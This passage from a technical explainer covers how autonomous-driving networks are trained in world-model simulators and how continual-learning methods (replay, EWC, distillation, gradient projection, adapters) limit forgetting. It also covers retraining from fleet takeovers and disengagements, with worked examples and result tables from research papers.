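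According to *openpilot 0.11*, the 2026 version of the world model has two billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes (almost five years) of driving video. It generates 12.2 images a second on one GPU. Reinforcement learning typically needs on the order of a billion images, which would take one GPU about 2.6 years to generate. Supplying the right action at every step makes training possible with far fewer images.

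When comma.ai commanded a 1 m sideways shift, the world model's images matched it almost as accurately as reprojected images, which follow such commands exactly. The larger improvement was in speed control. Reprojection could simulate only small changes in speed, and policies trained with it did not reliably settle at a sensible speed on highways. In a simulated test on an empty highway, the policy trained with the world model was much better at settling at a sensible speed from a range of starting speeds.

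Comma.ai deployed the method in two steps. In openpilot 0.10, the world model supplied the corrections, while reprojection still supplied the images. The new network steered the car but controlled speed only in an optional Experimental mode. In version 0.11, which *comma.ai openpilot* dates to 17 March 2026, the world model supplied the images too. Users of the test version now chose Experimental mode more often than the conventional cruise control. This suggests they liked how it drove, but the release notes do not show whether it was safer, because they report no rates of crashes or driver interventions.

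Comma.ai also argues that a policy smaller than the simulator will not exploit the simulator's faults. Being smaller does not guarantee this, because even a small network can detect a simple visual fault.

A world model can teach recovery without producing realistic images. Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, used one that predicts a compressed description of the scene, and trained the policy to return to descriptions typical of expert driving. With about 17 hours of CARLA training data, the policy achieved a driving score of 70, compared with 61 for a similar method that used almost five times as much data. It also did better than behaviour cloning with the same network design. These scores come from training and testing in CARLA, so they do not measure transfer to the road.

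### Responses to the car's actions

A simulator used for training must show the consequences of actions that nobody took in the recording. Comma.ai's 1 m test checks whether the camera view moves correctly, but not whether other drivers react correctly. Future anchoring may even make reactions less realistic, because the world model steers the scene towards the recorded future. For example, it can make a simulated traffic light turn green because the light did so in the recording. It still steers towards that future if the policy brakes much harder than the human did, even though the recorded future may no longer be plausible.

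Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, tested how simulated road users react to a car that the model doesn't control. They used TrafficBots V1.5, a world model that predicts the positions of road users rather than images, to simulate 4,393 recorded scenarios in two ways. In the first version, the model controlled every road user. In the second, the test car repeated its recorded path and the model controlled the rest. The second version was clearly less realistic in 17% to 30% of scenarios, depending on the threshold and on which road users they counted.

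In one scenario, the test car stopped for a yellow light, as it had in reality, and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it. A policy trained in this simulation would be penalized for stopping and could learn to drive through yellow lights. Realism changed most for the road users that mattered most to the test car, with an average change 68% larger than in the standard evaluation group.

This test was easy in one respect, because the test car did only what a human driver had done, while a policy in training behaves more strangely. To address this, Schofield and colleagues propose control dropout, in which some randomly chosen vehicles follow their recorded paths while the world model trains. The model then has to learn to react to vehicles it does not control.

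### The Waymo World Model

The simulator Waymo presented in February 2026 builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by giving a different driving action, moving road users or traffic signals, or describing new weather in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar.

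Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes where reconstruction fails, and that engineers can use it to ask whether a car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The answer depends on whether the simulated drivers react as real ones would. The announcement shows examples but gives no measurements of those reactions, the accuracy of the lidar data, or any change in how Waymo's cars drive after training with the model.

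One example shows a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. The flooded-road failures in San Antonio followed in April. The announcement does not say whether Waymo had trained or tested its driving policy on flood scenes, so the timing is not evidence of what caused the failures.

To teach a car to handle a flood, a generated flood scene must enter training with a reward or a corrective action that makes stopping or turning back better than driving on. For a policy that learns by trial and error, the simulator must also model how deep water affects a moving car, which isn't necessary for generating a convincing picture. The trained policy must then make the same choice on a real road, with real sensor data and other traffic.

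## Forgetting, and the methods that limit it

Training a network to handle floods can make it worse at roundabouts. The network stores all its skills in one set of weights, so changing the weights for one situation also changes its output in others. If the new data contain no roundabouts, nothing in the training corrects the damage. The simplest update, fine-tuning, trains the existing network further on the new data alone. Researchers observed as early as 1989 that fine-tuning quickly lowers performance on the old data, as Verwimp, Yang and colleagues recount in *CLAD* (2022).

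### How new training overwrites old skill

At each training step, the software computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights θ a small distance the opposite way:

θ′ = θ − η∇*L*_new(θ),

where η is the step size and *L*_new is the loss on the new data. For a small step, the loss on the old data changes by about

−η∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new.

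A training step lowers both the old and new losses if their gradients point in similar directions, but raises the old loss as it lowers the new one if they point in opposing directions. Fine-tuning never computes the old gradient, so it takes the step in both cases.

Suppose a network has a single weight, θ. The loss on the old data is ½ · 4θ², which is lowest at 0, and the loss on the new data is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Fine-tuning on the new data starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1. After ten steps the weight is 0.65, the new loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.06, and the old loss has risen from 0 to 0.85. With further training the weight approaches 1 and the old loss approaches 2. A real network has millions of weights, and some settings may give a low loss on both datasets, but fine-tuning does not search for them.

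### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also get worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) measures plasticity by how much a model can still improve on new data with a fixed amount of training.

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones and trained it again. After 50 rounds, its accuracy on the training images had fallen from 100% to the level of guessing.

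*SingularClip* (2026) describes three causes. Some neurons stop responding to almost all inputs, so they receive no gradient and stop learning. The training software also keeps a running average of past gradients, which may point the wrong way for new data. Finally, the weights tend to grow, and in networks with normalisation layers, larger weights mean smaller gradients, so the network learns more slowly. Engineers can reset inactive neurons, clear the stored gradients or penalise large weights, but Liu and Mou found no remedy that worked in every case. Penalising large weights kept one image network's accuracy nearly perfect but did not help the small network.

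Gradual change did much less damage, and accuracy stayed nearly perfect when Liu and Mou blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%. Random labels are also an extreme test, because nothing learned in one round helps in the next. In a task that let the network reuse what it had learned, accuracy on new images fell by only about 10% over 100 rounds. Driving is closer to the second task, since cars and lanes look broadly similar everywhere, so plasticity loss is probably a smaller problem than forgetting for a driving fleet. For an abrupt change, such as a move to a new city, engineers can raise the share of new data gradually, which also keeps old data in the training.

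### Retraining on all the data

A company that has kept its old data can train on old and new data together, which researchers call joint training. Damage to old skills then raises the total loss, so training counteracts it. The company can also start from fresh weights, which avoids plasticity loss. Researchers usually treat joint training as the upper limit on how well continual learning methods can perform.

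Retraining a large network on all the old and new data can take too much time and energy to be practical. The data also take up a lot of space, since a car with eight cameras that each save ten 1 MB images a second records 288 GB an hour. Alfarra, Cai and colleagues add in *SimCS* that privacy law, such as the EU's GDPR, may prevent a company from storing images, particularly if they come from several countries. A company that builds on another firm's network may never have had the original data.

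For a major release, a company with all its data and enough computing power has little reason to use anything else. The alternatives are more useful for frequent updates, such as the daily ones Alfarra and colleagues have in mind, and for data the company cannot keep.

### Replay

Replay approximates joint training by keeping a small buffer of old examples. Training minimises *L*_new + *L*_replay, where *L*_replay is the loss on examples drawn from the buffer. *Detection of Autonomous Shuttles in Urban Traffic Images Using Adaptive Residual Context* (2026) still lists high storage requirements as the drawback of replay. A company that is not allowed to keep any old images cannot use replay.

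The choice of examples matters more as the buffer gets smaller. A common rule, reservoir sampling, can be used even when the total amount of data is unknown. Once a buffer with *M* places is full, the *j*th example enters with probability *M*/*j* and replaces a random stored one. Every example so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. But if flooded roads make up 0.1% of the data, a buffer with 1,000 places holds one flooded road on average, and about 37% of the time it holds none. Engineers can reserve places for rare cases if they know which cases to look for.

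### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, stores no old examples. It keeps the old weights θ* and an estimate of how important each one was, and penalises changes to the important ones. Training minimises

*L*_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where *F*ᵢ is the importance of weight *i* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers usually estimate the importance from squared gradients on the old data, before they discard those data. A weight that hardly affected the old output gets a low value and can change freely.

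In the one-weight example, the old optimum is 0, the importance is 4 and λ is 1. Training then minimises ½(θ − 1)² + ½ · 4θ². The gradient is (θ − 1) + 4θ, which is zero at θ = 0.2. Fine-tuning would end at θ = 1, with an old loss of 2 and a new loss of 0. At θ = 0.2, the old loss is only 0.08, but the new loss is 0.32.

Joint training would give the same answer here, because the penalty equals the old loss. In a real network the penalty matches the old loss only roughly, and only near the old weights. The result also depends on the estimated importance and λ. If the engineers estimated the importance as 1 instead of 4, the weight would move to 0.5 and the old loss would be 0.5. If they kept the importance at 4 but set λ to 10, the weight would stop at 0.02, and the network would learn almost nothing new.

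### Distillation and gradient projection

Distillation protects the network's outputs and lets the weights change. The engineers keep a copy of the old network, run the new data through it, and penalise the new network for giving different answers:

*L*_new(θ) + λ × the average of ‖*f*_θ(*x*) − *f*_old(*x*)‖² over the new data *x*.

Distillation needs no old data either, but it compares the two networks only on the new data. If that data was all recorded in sunny weather, the new network can get worse in snow without any penalty. Distillation also preserves the old network's mistakes.

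Gradient projection changes the training step itself. A method called A-GEM computes the gradient *g*_old on stored examples and compares it with the gradient *g* on the new data. If *g* · *g*_old is negative, the step would raise the old loss, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *g*_old / ‖*g*_old‖²) *g*_old.

With *g* = (3, −1) and *g*_old = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0), so the first weight still changes in full and the second does not change. In the one-weight example, training would stop after its first step, at θ = 0.1, because the two gradients then point in opposite directions. The old loss would be only 0.02, but the new loss would still be 0.41. Joint training would damage the old skill more but improve performance on the new data more. A-GEM also uses the average gradient over its stored examples, so the loss on a rare case can rise as long as the average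 loss does not.

### Adapters and experts

Engineers can also leave the old weights unchanged and train additional ones. In LoRA, a widely used method, the product of two narrow matrices, together called an adapter, is added to a large, frozen matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, an adapter of width 8 has 64,000 weights to train instead of 16 million. If there are several adapters, often called experts, a router selects the one that fits the current scene.

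Switching the adapter off restores the old network exactly. With the adapter on, the network can forget just as it would after fine-tuning, so the protection depends on the router. Joint training allows what the network learns about fog to improve its driving in rain, but this method doesn't unless the experts share some weights.

### Day, night and bad weather

In 2021, Verwimp and colleagues ran a competition on continual learning with dashcam images from Chinese cities. For one test, they cut 22,249 road users out of the images and showed them to a network in the order they were recorded over three days and three nights. The network had to sort them into six classes, such as cars, pedestrians and tricycles. The organisers tested it after every switch between day and night and averaged its accuracy over the classes, because cars far outnumber everything else. If 90% of the objects were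 cars, a network that labelled every object a car would be 90% accurate overall, but its average over the six classes would be only 17%.

Fine-tuning scored 36.8%. Replay with 1,000 stored images, divided equally among the classes, scored 53.5%. The three best entries scored between 64.5% and 68.6%, and all used some form of replay.

In the second test, a network learned to find objects in images of city streets by day, then motorways, then night, then rain. Fine-tuning reached a mean average precision of 59.8, and the winning team reached 74.7. That team used replay and distillation, but it gained more than 15 points by switching to a Swin Transformer, a larger type of network. The switch also cut forgetting from 14.3 points to 1.7. The third-placed team also used replay but scored 59.0, slightly less than fine-tuning. The choice of network therefore mattered at least as much as the method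 used to limit forgetting.

In *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Masana and colleagues stored only a small set of statistics for each type of weather. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal signal and divide by a standard deviation. Fog shifts these signals, so the means and deviations from clear weather no longer fit. The researchers froze all the weights, recalculated only these statistics from unlabelled images, and saved one set for each type of weather. When the weather changes, the software loads the matching set.

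They tested the method on German street images with artificial weather, in the order clear, dense fog, heavy rain and snow. Each method made one pass through the new data. The scores are mean average precision, averaged over all the conditions encountered so far, and every method started at 91.7 in clear weather.

| Method | After fog | After rain | After snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 58.9 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
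| Fine-tuning | 34.0 | 67.6 | 39.6 |
| Stored statistics | 66.2 | 68.8 | 59.7 |
| Joint training | 79.7 | 85.4 | 84.9 |

The stored statistics cause no forgetting, provided the car identifies the weather correctly, but the network learns little from them. Because earlier scores cannot change, the averages imply scores of about 41 in fog, 74 in rain and 32 in snow. When training continued until the scores stopped improving, fine-tuning ended at 76.2 and joint training at 97.2, while the stored statistics stayed at 59.7.

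### Simulated images in place of old ones

Alfarra and colleagues looked for an alternative to replay that did not require storing images of real streets. Their 2024 method, SimCS, mixes simulated images into every update.

Their network labels each pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. It learned from four datasets in order of publication: German cities in clear weather, Indian roads, American roads, and Swiss roads in bad weather. At each step it received eight real images, trained on them four times and then lost access to them. SimCS added eight simulated images to each batch, with the same loss for both:

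*L*(real images) + *L*(simulated images).

The simulated images came either from CARLA, with random camera positions, or from VIPER, a set of computer-game images. A simulator produces the pixel labels automatically, but its classes differ from those of the real datasets. The researchers merged or renamed classes where they could and dropped the rest, which left 13 of the 19 real classes for CARLA and 15 for VIPER.

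The simulated streets stay the same while the real data change from country to country. If training on Indian roads makes the network worse at recognising pavements, the loss on simulated pavements rises, and training adjusts the weights to correct this. SimCS can therefore protect only skills that the simulated scenes also require.

In the one-weight example, suppose the simulated images resemble the old data but don't match them, and their loss is ½ · 4(θ − 0.1)². Training on the new and simulated data together gives θ = 0.28. The old loss is then 0.16, compared with 2 after fine-tuning, although the training used no old data. If the simulated loss counted ten times as much, the weight would end at 0.12, close to the best value for the simulated images but far from the best value for the new roads.

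The table gives the final score on each dataset. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over the classes.

| Method | Germany | India | US | Switzerland | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 40.1 | 37.9 | 35.1 | 48.9 | 40.5 |
| EWC | 41.5 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 47.9 | 41.0 |
| Distillation | 44.5 | 41.9 | 34.6 | 46.3 | 41.8 |
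| Fine-tuning with CARLA | 44.6 | 39.6 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 43.4 |
| Fine-tuning with VIPER | 45.4 | 43.8 | 40.0 | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| Replay, 800 images | 47.4 | 47.8 | 40.9 | 48.8 | 46.2 |
| Replay with VIPER | 48.5 | 50.0 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 48.3 |
| Joint training | 62.7 | 63.6 | 49.6 | 62.0 | 59.5 |

Simulated images helped more than EWC or distillation, even though both of those methods used information about when the dataset changed. Stored real images helped more than simulated ones, and combining the two kinds of images helped most. Joint training still performed far better, partly because it went through all the data 30 times.

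SimCS needs more computing because it trains on twice as many images per step, but the extra computing does not explain the gain. Fine-tuning with twice as many training passes reached 39.1 on the Indian roads, compared with 43.8 for SimCS with VIPER. Some of the gain comes from better learning in general rather than less forgetting. Before the network had trained on any of the Swiss roads, it scored 39.0 on them with VIPER, compared with 34.9 without it.

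The simulated images were most useful during the updates. A network that trained on VIPER only before the updates averaged 42.3, while one that continued to receive VIPER images during them averaged 46.7, slightly more than replay alone. SimCS helped with up to about five simulated images for each real one, but with eight or more it did worse than plain fine-tuning on three of the four datasets.

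### Lane detection on new roads

In *Adapt, But Don't Forget*, Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network forgets less if most of it stays frozen. They trained a lane detector on CULane, a large dataset of urban roads, and then fine-tuned different parts of it. One copy learned CurveLanes, which has more curved roads, and another learned airport taxiways, which have a single line down the middle. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of lanes found with the share of detections that were correct.

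| Part retrained | CULane after curves | Curves | CULane after taxiways | Taxiways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.1 | 65.9 | 79.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,315 bias values | 76.4 | 71.0 | 14.6 | 1.2 |
| Output layers | 71.2 | 75.2 | 0.8 | 80.1 |
| Whole network | 66.5 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 92.8 |

Freezing most of the network gave little protection against a large change. Retraining only 1,315 of its 5.6 million parameters for the taxiways destroyed most of the old skill and taught the network almost nothing new. Taxiways are an extreme case, and even then a driving system would never need to forget the road. The losses after training on curved roads are more relevant to cars, and in that case the network forgot more as the researchers retrained more of it.

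Khan and colleagues avoided the losses by keeping the original network and adding a branch for each new dataset, with a router to choose the branch. With fully separate branches, the detector still scored 79.1 on CULane and matched the fine-tuned scores on the other two datasets, but it needed three times as many parameters. When the branches shared their early layers, it needed only 6.8 million parameters in total and scored 76.6 on the curved roads and 86.6 on the taxiways.

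The router identified the dataset correctly in at least 99.6% of images. At ten images a second and an error rate of 0.4%, it would still choose the wrong branch every 25 seconds on average. The task was also easier than the one a car would face, because the datasets differ in their cameras and settings, while a city street can turn gradually into a winding road.

### Forecasting traffic at eight locations

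In *H2C*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict where another vehicle will be in three seconds. The data came from eight locations, in this order: an intersection and a roundabout in the US, a roundabout and a motorway merge in China, a roundabout in Germany, two more US intersections, and a second Chinese merge. Training used each example once, in batches of eight. A forecast counted as a miss if it was off by more than 1 m to the side, or by more than a limit of 1 to 2 m along the road that depended on speed.

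The network with no protection against forgetting missed 21.6% of the time at the first intersection after training there. Its miss rate at that intersection rose to 28.5% after it trained on the American roundabout, and to 50.4% after it trained on the Chinese roundabout. The Chinese roundabout supplied only 3,400 examples, so about 425 training steps caused most of the increase.

H2C is a replay method with two buffers. It fills one by reservoir sampling and keeps the other varied by being less likely to store a new example whose gradient is very similar to those of stored examples. For each stored example, H2C also saves the network's output at the time and penalises later deviations from it, as distillation does.

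Lin and colleagues measured forgetting as backward transfer, the average rise in error on earlier tasks. If *R*ₙ,ᵢ is the error on task *i* after training on task *n*, it equals

(1/(*n* − 1)) Σ (*R*ₙ,ᵢ − *R*ᵢ,ᵢ),

summed over the tasks before *n*. They repeated the experiment with the first five, six, seven and eight locations. On average, H2C reduced forgetting by 22.71 percentage points, from a 24.6-point rise in the miss rate to a 1.9-point rise. This is a relative reduction of about 92%. The paper also gives an average reduction of 5.26 m in the position error, but that is the sum over the four experiments, and the average is about 1.3 m.

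| Method, eight locations | Final miss rate | Rise at earlier locations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 30.8 points |
| Random replay with old outputs | 17.1% | 14.2 points |
| Replay chosen for variety | 10.4% | 8.0 points |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 8.8% | 4.1 points |
| H2C | 5.1% | 3.0 points |
| Joint training | 4.1% | – |

Each method with a buffer stored 2,000 examples, or 0.8% of the data. H2C did better than joint training in the three shorter experiments, but joint training used each example only once, while H2C reused its stored examples repeatedly. With more passes over the data, joint training might have done better in every experiment.

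Random replay protected the locations unevenly. After three locations, its miss rate had risen by 37.6 points at the first intersection and by 12.8 points at the American roundabout. The roundabout had supplied twice as many examples, so its examples took up about twice as much of the buffer. With H2C, the miss rate rose by 1.0 and 1.1 points, respectively.

Lin and colleagues leave the effect on the car's own driving to future work. A planner can forget in the same way when a company updates it, and Li and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem.

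### Rare skills and average scores

A network's average score can improve even as it forgets how to handle a rare, dangerous situation. Suppose 1% of test scenes show flooded roads. Before an update, a driving system handles 96% of ordinary scenes and 90% of flooded ones correctly. Afterwards it handles 97% and 40%. Its average rises from 95.9% to 96.4%, but it fails on flooded roads six times as often. If a failure on a flooded road does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the expected harm per scene more than quadruples. An update can also erase a learned safety limit without anyone noticing, because ordinary driving rarely tests it.

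Backward transfer has the same weakness, since it is also an average. Poor learning can also improve the backward transfer score, as Verwimp and colleagues point out, because a network that never learned a task well has little to forget. With stored weather statistics, for example, a network forgets nothing but scores about 32 in snow.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured what driving networks forget about rare objects. They studied vision-language models, which learn from a very wide range of images and text before engineers fine-tune them for driving. Companies want these models partly because they may recognise things that driving data seldom contain. From about 200,000 driving scenes, the researchers selected 1,000 with the rarest contents, such as geese or a police officer in the road. They asked each model to name the important objects and answer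 questions about traffic, and another language model graded the answers.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Traffic questions | Important objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on driving | 28.7 | 36.8 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 35.4 | 23.6 |
| One LoRA adapter | 22.3 | 23.8 |
| Several expert adapters | 35.0 | 27.4 |
| Experts and learned prompts | 41.0 | 29.0 |

Full fine-tuning improved the model's answers about traffic by almost a quarter, but the model then found about a third fewer of the important objects. A company that tested only the traffic answers would have approved the update. With a single LoRA adapter, the drop in objects found was almost as large, and the model also gave worse answers about traffic.

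The test may exaggerate the loss, because the model had to mention the objects without a hint, and a model that has learned to give short answers may leave out things it still recognises. But the researchers also found that a fine-tuned driving model overlooked kerbs and rocks its original version had recognised, and planned unsafe paths as a result. Their own method, which combines expert adapters with learned prompts, gave the best answers about traffic but still lost 21% of the original model's score on important objects.

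## Learning from failures found in deployment

Some of the most useful new training data come from the fleet's own failures. When a driver takes over or a car narrowly misses a cyclist, the vehicle saves a recording. Engineers then look for similar cases, find the moment when the policy went wrong, supply a better action for that moment and retrain the policy. A person or a program has to work out the better action, because the recording shows only what happened.

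### What a takeover recording contains

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers must supervise the system, and at each takeover the car saves the 30 seconds before and after it, including the sensor data, the paths the network planned and the driver's correction. Removing faulty recordings left 11,162 takeovers.

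Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h fails to slow for a pedestrian, and the driver starts braking 14 m before the crossing. Stopping in time requires an emergency stop at 6.9 m/s². Two seconds earlier, the car was 42 m away and could have stopped by braking at 2.3 m/s². The recording doesn't mark that earlier moment as the mistake and contains no gentle braking to copy, so a policy that imitates it learns to drive on for two seconds and then brake hard.

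Some takeovers are also unnecessary. The driver may have been nervous or wanted to stop at a shop. Since the car never carried out its plan, nobody knows whether the plan would have worked, and imitating the driver could teach the policy to avoid a good manoeuvre.

### DAgger

More recordings of good driving would not solve this, because they contain few recoveries. Suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance of making its first mistake at each step and cannot recover, so every later step is also wrong. In a 20-second drive of 200 steps, it would average about 19 wrong steps, compared with 0.2 if it could correct each mistake at the next step.

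Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed the original answer, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The policy drives, sometimes sharing control with an expert, and gets into situations of its own making. The expert then labels each of these situations with the correct action. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the training step as a formula. If *D*ₜ is the set of all situations collected up to round *t*, the next policy is the one that minimises

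Σ ℓ(π(*s*), π*(*s*)), summed over every *s* in *D*ₜ,

where π* is the expert and ℓ measures the difference between the two actions. The new policy then drives, makes different mistakes, and the process repeats. Because each round trains on all the earlier data, DAgger also protects old skills.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. In the Mario tests, the expert was a near-optimal planner that could label any situation. A human expert would have to give the correct steering angle for thousands of situations without driving the car. A later variant, HG-DAgger, gets its corrections from human takeovers, but these start only when the person decides to intervene.

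### R2LPL: searching for the correction

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) replaces the expert with a search. Its method, R2LPL (rollout-retrieval lifelong policy learning), works with a planner that scores 4,096 fixed four-second paths and follows the highest-scoring one. A correction is therefore a different path from the same set.

In each cycle, the planner first drives nuPlan scenarios in closed-loop simulation while all other road users follow their recorded movements. The software saves the situations in the four seconds before the planner collides or leaves the road. It also saves near misses, where a collision is predicted in less than a second, and clear disagreements with the human driver, such as when the planner waited but the human moved off. It discards everything after a failure.

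Next, the software checks whether the car could still have recovered. For each saved situation, it tests up to 1,024 candidate paths against rules for safety, staying on the road, following the route, progress and comfort. If no path passes, the mistake happened earlier, and the software drops the situation because it contains no good action to learn.

If several paths pass, the software ranks them. When the car is within 1 m of the human driver's recorded position, at about the same speed and heading, similarity to the human's path counts for 80% of the ranking, and the rules and the route count for 10% each. When the car is up to 5 m away, the human's path may no longer make sense, so the weights change to 5% for the human's path, 65% for the rules and 30% for the route. Farther away, the human's path does not count. In this invented example, changing the weights reverses the choice.

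| Candidate path | Rules | Route | Human | Total within 1 m | Total at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the human did | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Brake, then return slowly | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Finally, the planner trains on the new corrections together with up to 4,096 stored ones from earlier cycles. The training loss is

*L*(new) + *L*(stored) + 0.25 *L*(old scores) + 0.25 *L*(human driving).

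Like distillation, the third term penalises changes to the scores the planner gave in the stored situations. The software spreads the stored examples over different kinds of scene and failure. The updated planner then drives the scenarios again.

The table shows the results on Test14-hard, a set of 272 difficult nuPlan scenarios. Higher is better in every column.

| Cycle | Total score | Collision avoidance | Time to collision | Progress |
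|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.67 | 75.55 | 64.76 | 94.81 |
| 1 | 71.64 | 91.36 | 84.92 | 74.68 |
| 2 | 78.63 | 91.54 | 82.72 | 87.78 |
| 3 | 80.70 | 94.85 | 84.56 | 88.87 |
| 4 | 83.00 | 94.49 | 85.66 | 90.16 |
| 5 | 83.52 | 93.20 | 85.29 | 91.80 |

The first cycle made the planner much safer but also much slower, and later cycles recovered most of the lost progress. Collision avoidance was best after the third cycle and then fell by 1.65 points, the equivalent of four or five scenarios. The total score kept rising, so a company that looked only at the total would have released the fifth version despite this decline.

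Gong and colleagues also tested versions without some of the parts.

| Training data | Cycle 1 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving in the same scenarios | 60.8 | – | – |
| The planner's own situations, with the human's path as the target | 66.4 | 65.6 | 63.6 |
| Searched corrections, without replay | 71.3 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| Searched corrections with replay, without human driving | 72.4 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
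| Full method | 71.6 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

The search accounted for almost all of the gain in the first cycle, and replay mattered more in later cycles. Recordings of human driving added almost nothing, even though they came from the test scenarios.

All these failures happened in simulation, and the planner received the exact positions of other road users. Real failures can start with a misread camera image, and a company cannot send a real car back to the same moment to try again. Gong and colleagues also corrected and scored the planner on the same scenarios, so the results show how well the method repairs known failures but give little evidence about new ones. When the other vehicles reacted instead of repeating their recorded movements, the planner's score still rose from 65.25 to 78.38, but the places and starting situations were the same. The rules used to select the corrections also measure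 much the same qualities as the nuPlan score. The method can supply only corrections on its list of paths.

### Learning from real takeovers

Ren and colleagues applied a similar search to their production cars. For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, they shifted the driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. This is not enough on its own, because braking hard two seconds earlier in the pedestrian example would stop the car 28 m before the crossing, and an evasive turn made earlier can take the car off the road. They therefore added the network's own 32 planned paths, and random variations of them, to the search.

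A second network learned to score these candidates. For ordinary driving and for driving after a takeover, it learned to prefer paths close to the recorded one. Before a takeover, its training added the loss

ln(1 + e^(*s*_rec − *s*_alt)),

where *s*_rec is the score of the recorded path and *s*_alt is a kind of average over the alternatives. The loss falls as the recorded path's score drops below the others. The scorer thus learns that the recorded driving was probably bad, without anyone having to label a particular alternative as good. If the best candidate clearly beat the recorded path, it became the new training target, which happened in about 34% of cases.

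They tested the retrained network in 587 reconstructed scenes from other takeovers, with all other traffic replaying its recorded movements. The table gives the percentage of scenes completed without a collision or other failure.

| Network | Cut-ins | Oncoming traffic | Passing an obstacle | Junctions | Unprotected left turns | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed version | 86.9 | 61.4 | 40.8 | 67.7 | 42.6 | 70.9 |
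| Imitates the drivers | 84.9 | 79.0 | 38.8 | 74.1 | 63.8 | 75.3 |
| Searched targets | 92.7 | 82.5 | 51.0 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 81.6 |

Direct imitation helped overall but did slightly worse on cut-ins and on passing an obstacle. These losses amount to about five scenes and one scene respectively, so they could be due to chance. The gain from searched targets was larger but depended on the settings. With three shifted corrections per moment instead of five, the success rate was 75.9%, barely better than imitation. All the test scenes came from takeovers, so the results don't show whether ordinary driving got worse.

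Other projects create the takeovers in simulation. *TakeAD* (2025) first imitates an expert's interventions, as DAgger does, and then trains the policy to prefer the expert's actions to its own. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Learning from Mistakes*, also trained on the second before each takeover. No correct steering exists for that second, so they taught their vision-language model to output a warning, such as an instruction to stop for a collision risk, and relied on the link between its language and its driving. The average time to collision was almost 12% higher than with an existing model. In their experiments, a rule-based program with perfect information about the CARLA simulator took over, so unlike a person, it was never distracted, nervous or late.

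### Buses that fail in the same places

Autonomous buses drive the same route every day, and their disengagements, in which a person takes control, cluster at places such as unprotected turns and busy merges. In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected disengagements from buses on real city routes. Because many had nothing to do with poor planning, the team replayed them in simulation and kept 756 in which the planner consistently failed.

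From each event they generated safe and unsafe variants. For a safe variant, they moved the bus slightly or removed road users who did not affect it. For an unsafe one, they inserted a braking vehicle ahead, for instance, or pushed the bus towards a collision. The network converts each scene into a list of numbers, *z*, and contrastive training makes the original more similar to the safe variant, *z*⁺, than to the unsafe one, *z*⁻. The loss is

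−ln[ e^(sim(*z*, *z*⁺)/τ) / (e^(sim(*z*, *z*⁺)/τ) + e^(sim(*z*, *z*⁻)/τ)) ],

where sim measures similarity and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. If both variants are equally similar to the original, the loss is 0.69. With τ at 0.1 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, it falls to 0.13. The planner also imitated the drivers' corrections, and a further term limited how far it could move from the previous version.

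| Planner | Score | Collision avoidance | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 44.6 | 94.6 | 42.9 | 61.3 | 41.1 |
| Imitates the corrections | 51.5 | 94.5 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 44.5 |
| Imitation with safe variants | 51.2 | 94.1 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 37.7 |
| Full method | 69.7 | 96.5 | 85.7 | 58.7 | 75.4 |

Yang and colleagues report an improvement of 48.6%, but the improvement calculated from their scores is 56% over the original planner and 35% over direct imitation. They tested the new planner on more than 2,500 past disengagements replayed in simulation, and do not state whether these included the 756 training events. An overlap would matter less for a bus than for a taxi, because a bus will return to the same junctions. They also give no disengagement rate for buses that drove with the new planner.

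### How companies use fleet logs

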